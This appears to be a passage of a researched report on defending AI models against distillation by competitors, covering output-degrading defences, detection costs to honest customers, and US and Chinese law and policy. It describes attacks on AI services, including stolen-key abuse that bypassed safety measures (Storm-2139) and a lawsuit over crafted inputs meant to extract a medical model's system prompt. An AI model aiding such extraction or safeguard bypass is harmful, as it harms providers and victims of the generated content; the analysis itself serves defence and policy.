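Some researchers try to produce answers that are useful to a person but teach a student model little. *The Distillation Game* describes a method called Product-of-Experts, which needs little compute. The teacher writes with the help of a smaller model that stands in for the student. A student learns most from words it wouldn't have chosen itself, so the method steers the teacher away from the answers that would teach the student most.

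In its simplest form, a product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each word and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier sofa delivery example, the teacher gave Thursday, Friday and Monday probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student gave them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The products are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05, which rescale to about 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. The student now has less to learn from the answers, but the shop's customers are almost twice as likely to be told "Monday", the teacher's least likely answer. A provider has to keep this effect small enough that its paying customers don't notice.

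Researchers have often tested such defences on student models that train on whatever they receive. *The Distillation Game* lets the student give more weight to the most valuable examples. On two sets of maths problems, these adaptive students recovered substantially more ability despite the best existing defences than students in the usual tests did. Much of the apparent advantage over Product-of-Experts of defences that require more computation also disappeared. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

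The results of Javaheri and colleagues are another reason for caution, because reinforcement learning can improve a student model that scores poorly just after distillation. The useful measure is how good the final model is and how much computation the attacker needed to train it.

The American agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that their suggestions include varying responses, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct conclusions by different routes and writing in an inconsistent style. A provider could also send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. They might then spend months collecting poor data instead of switching to another account.

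### Identity checks, tiers and shared warnings

Closing an account is more effective if its owner can't easily open another. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups after its February investigation, and OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. A provider might ask for an identity document or evidence that a company does business, though shell companies can still pass some of these checks.

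A provider can apply stricter checks to customers who want more access. It could let a new customer chat after confirming a phone number, require company details for large volumes, and give detailed probabilities only to people who explain why they need them. Most customers would then never have to show a passport, and an attacker would have to pass the strictest check to get the most revealing access. However, the accounts with the most access would become more valuable to steal, as METR's experience with attackers suggests.

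Identity checks can't stop a distiller from buying conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) calls this method elusive, because the original users may have had no part in the distillation. A provider could try to stop resellers from collecting logs, but it has little control over a conversation once it has sent the answer.

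Companies also exchange indicators, such as network addresses or payment details connected with a campaign. Anthropic shares them with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave its findings from the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. Sharing helps because attackers banned by one company will often try another. But it also spreads mistakes. If an indicator is an address that hundreds of students use, several companies may block the same innocent people, who can't see where the warning came from.

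RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive or the resulting models worse. That seems plausible as long as good answers cost far less than the research behind them. A partial defence can still be worthwhile if it delays a competitor, because the answers lose value as newer models come out.

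### What the defences cost everyone else

A provider that compares queries across accounts has to process what all its customers ask and keep some record of it. Converting the text into numbers hides the exact words but can still reveal the subject.

The comparison can also leak information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that an extraction detector with a shared log of queries could let an attacker test what others have asked. If the detector blocks requests that closely resemble earlier ones, a competitor could submit the furniture shop's confidential recall notice, and an unexpected block would suggest that somebody had already sent it. The provider can reduce this risk by not reacting immediately to a single match, but the delay gives real extractors more time.

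Some honest customers closely resemble distillers. CNAS notes that many developers distil models with permission. Companies and researchers also test models by sending them hundreds of standard questions. When Khilar simulated an honest team running such tests from ten accounts, the most robust detector flagged the team every week, as it had the distillers. When the team used three accounts, the detector flagged it in 34% of weeks.

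A ban can do more damage to such a customer than a slightly worse answer would do to a distiller. If the provider closed the furniture shop's account by mistake, the shop's assistant would stop working for every shopper. A provider could first ask for an explanation, then limit the account's volume, and close it only after a person has examined the evidence. These steps give attackers more time, but in the example of a million accounts they could spare thousands of honest customers.

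Secretly giving a customer worse answers is a harder mistake to correct, because a customer who doesn't know about it can't appeal. If the provider in that example had sent every flagged account to a weaker model, about 91% of the affected accounts would have belonged to honest customers. They would have paid for one model and received another, as happens to customers of dishonest resellers. They might have blamed their own software or decided that the model wasn't good enough for their work. The advisory recommends that providers alter responses after confirming malicious distillation, but it allows them to secretly switch an account to a weaker model on suspicion alone. Requiring strong evidence for both would protect more customers.

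Independent researchers have a problem because a good test of a defence often looks the same as an attack on it. To expose the flaw in encrypted reasoning, researchers had to do what attackers were doing, and OpenAI later confirmed that the paths they found were real. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company valued independent research on its models and had begun building short-term fixes. If automatic bans had stopped the study early, the companies might have learned about the flaw later, or only from attackers.

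A provider can let known researchers register their accounts and agree with them on what they may test. Registration works well for finding technical flaws but poorly for checking whether the provider treats customers fairly, because a provider that knows which accounts belong to researchers could give those accounts the best answers. Anyone checking whether ordinary customers are secretly getting a weaker model has to test from an account that looks like any other, and risks losing that account.

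## When is such access illegal, and what have governments done?

A provider can close a customer's account for breaking its terms, but breaking them isn't necessarily a crime. Whether it is depends mostly on how the customer got access and what the law counts as permission.

### Using a stolen password or key

Using someone else's credentials without permission is a crime in most countries. More than 70 have joined the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, whose members must outlaw intentional access to a computer system "without right". Others, including China, have similar laws.

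In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" to obtain information. Having a stolen key that works is not authorization, because neither its owner nor the provider agreed to let the thief use it.

Other parts of the CFAA fit LLMjacking closely. One covers people who gain something of value by fraud. It exempts those who gain only computer use worth no more than $5,000 in a year, but METR's thief used that much in about four hours on average. Another prohibits trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud, which could apply to people who sell stolen keys. A reseller's customer who doesn't know about the theft is harder to prosecute, because prosecutors have to prove intent.

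### Van Buren and the open gate

The CFAA also applies to anyone who "exceeds authorized access", meaning someone who is allowed to use a computer but obtains information from it that they aren't entitled to. American courts used to disagree about whether this covered people who broke a rule on how to use information they were allowed to see.

The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they look at permitted information for a bad reason. The majority compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down.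 It warned that the government's broader reading could make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer.

Suppose a clerk at the furniture shop is allowed to open customers' orders and sells one customer's address. After *Van Buren*, the clerk probably hasn't violated the CFAA, though the sale may break other laws. The CFAA probably does apply if the clerk gets the shop's AI assistant to open a payroll folder that the clerk isn't allowed to see.

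The ruling makes it hard to prosecute someone who opens an account honestly and then saves the answers to train a rival model, because the provider gave that customer access and the customer saw only what any other customer could see. But the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can restrict access or whether a contract or policy can too.

Accounts opened with false details are harder to classify, because the provider issued the credentials, but to someone who lied about their name or location. A prosecutor could argue that blocking a country denies access to people there, and that using a proxy circumvents the block. A defence lawyer could answer that lying on a sign-up form only breaks the terms of service, and that the Supreme Court warned in *Van Buren* against turning such breaches into crimes.

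The prosecutor's argument is stronger if the provider has already banned the user. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that the company Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation after Facebook told it to stop. Alibaba allegedly moved to new accounts after a ban, which looks more like that case than a first sign-up under an invented name does. Paying with a stolen card is a crime in any case.

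### When only the answers are taken

Providers often rely on contract law against distillation. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission to train competing systems, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A provider can sue a customer who breaks such a term, but may struggle to prove how much money it lost. It also can't easily enforce the contract against someone who never agreed to it, such as a company that bought transcripts from a reseller.

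Copyright law can also hinder a contract claim. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts. One reason was that X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. AI providers could face the same objection. OpenAI's terms, for example, give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the output.

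Copyright may not protect a model's answers, because American law requires a human author. It also doesn't protect facts or methods, and a student model can learn a method without copying the teacher's code or weights. A system prompt is more likely to be protected because a person usually wrote it, although a short list of practical instructions may not be original enough.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights fit this definition well, and so does a reasoning trace that the provider encrypts. An answer that the provider sells to anyone who asks is harder to call secret. American law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works.

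However, the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so using a false account could make otherwise lawful study illegal. The quantity taken may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court said that taking millions of public insurance quotes with a bot might misappropriate the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make the same argument about millions of answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it a novel question whether answers extracted this way qualify as trade secrets. It suggests that unauthorised-access charges may better fit campaigns that used false accounts, but notes that indictments against people in China would be hard to enforce.

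### Microsoft against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people under the CFAA in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they used stolen AI keys and custom software to break into computers running its Azure OpenAI services and produce harmful content. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft also relied on copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, and on Virginia's rules against trespass and interference with business.

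In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as part of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, then changed what the AI services could do and resold access. Users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other images, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

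Microsoft's claim of illegal access is fairly simple if it can prove the keys were stolen. Making defendants in four places obey an American court is harder. A civil suit can still disrupt them, and Microsoft says an early court order let it seize a website the group depended on. It is unclear whether the case has produced a judgment or settlement, so the claims against the four remain allegations.

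### OpenEvidence against Pathway

A lawsuit between two medical AI companies raised the question of whether extracting a system prompt is illegal. OpenEvidence runs a service that answers clinical questions and restricts non-medical use. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to gain access, then sending dozens of inputs designed to make the model reveal how it worked. OpenEvidence's complaint quoted a Pathway co-founder as seeking its "full prompt with exemplars", meaning the instructions and their worked examples.

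Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret, that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites, and that OpenEvidence hadn't shown a breach of its terms. The CFAA argument is weaker if users had to prove they were health professionals, because the site then isn't fully public. But such a check does little to restrict access if it accepts anyone who types in a doctor's details.

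The court never reached a judgment on these questions in the Pathway case. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was already suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 but kept the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations against Doximity instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence settled with a third competitor about a week later, on terms that weren't immediately available.

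OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claims against Doximity. Bloomberg Law reports that Judge Richard Stearns let OpenEvidence's claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. Still, the decision suggests that a company may have a better chance of challenging how a competitor gained access than of proving that its prompt was a trade secret.

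### Bills in Congress

In a letter to the House Select Committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research and said Chinese companies were using networks of unauthorised resellers. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said these companies had moved beyond collecting reasoning to combining generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training. Just Security reports that OpenAI suggested sharing intelligence and developing best practices.

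Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the main bill on distillation in the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), on 15 April, and the House referred it to the Foreign Affairs Committee. It would require the Secretary of State to identify and publicly name foreign groups that extract the abilities of closed American models, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The government could then restrict exports to those groups or freeze their assets. The bill apparently hadn't become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

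A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reported on the bill in October, before its release, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing between developers. If courts or other agencies adopted that definition, it could affect much more than the voluntary standards.

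### Threats of sanctions and limits on chips

The Trump administration promised a crackdown in April. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark wouldn't show how the developers got the text.

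Bessent also raised the possibility of using the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Just Security recommends starting with this list because officials need only "reasonable cause", based on specific facts, to add a company. But listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and a listing wouldn't prevent a company from buying an AI model's answers through a reseller.

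The United States had apparently not sanctioned any company for distillation by late November. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported no Entity List action for distillation as of October. The Commerce Department added one of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiaries to the list on 23 November, but it did so citing the risk of chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba called the decision a mistake.

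A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It could hinder distillers, but it applies whether or not a company distils. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source told reporters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. If that is right, the American companies' own defences may have hindered distillers more than any law aimed at distillation has.

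### China's response

At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases be theft of intellectual property. According to an American official cited by The Straits Times, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, China publicly rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware.

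China also encourages distillation at home. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports it for industrial uses, though Chinese government documents contain no instructions for companies to copy American models. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according to a person familiar with the discussions. They may want to know which uses their government would defend.

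### Is distillation theft?

American companies spend billions of dollars on research and try to recover the money by selling access to their models. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that foreign competitors could stay 6 to 12 months behind them while spending 5–10% as much. Those figures are a politician's estimate, but the concern is reasonable because a competitor that avoids much of the research cost can charge less. Just Security also warns that skills taken from American models could reach China's armed forces without the original safeguards.

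Critics answer that the American companies also trained their models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Anthropic forbids competitors to train on its output, yet it has argued in court that it couldn't license enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price".

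Distillation is also common enough that researchers describe it openly. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in a 2024 paper how it used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Tom's Hardware, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so using it doesn't require false accounts.

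The criticism of American companies is a good argument against the claim that learning from someone else's output is always theft, but it doesn't excuse false identities or stolen cards. The judge in the authors' case against Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2025, before the settlement. He ruled that training on the books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. His ruling concerned copyright and doesn't decide any distillation case, but it shows that a court can judge how a company obtained material separately from how the company used it.

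Fraud and breach of contract describe most of the alleged conduct better than "theft" does, because the provider still has its model but loses income and part of its lead over competitors. Neither claim requires a court to decide who owns the model's answers.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2025 that it should make intentional distillation a crime when it violates a provider's terms of service. Companies could then change what counts as a crime by editing their terms, which is close to the problem the Supreme Court tried to avoid in *Van Buren*. Prosecutors could also charge a student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers. A law against using false identities or evading a ban to collect answers would cover the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe and leave the student's case to contract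 law.
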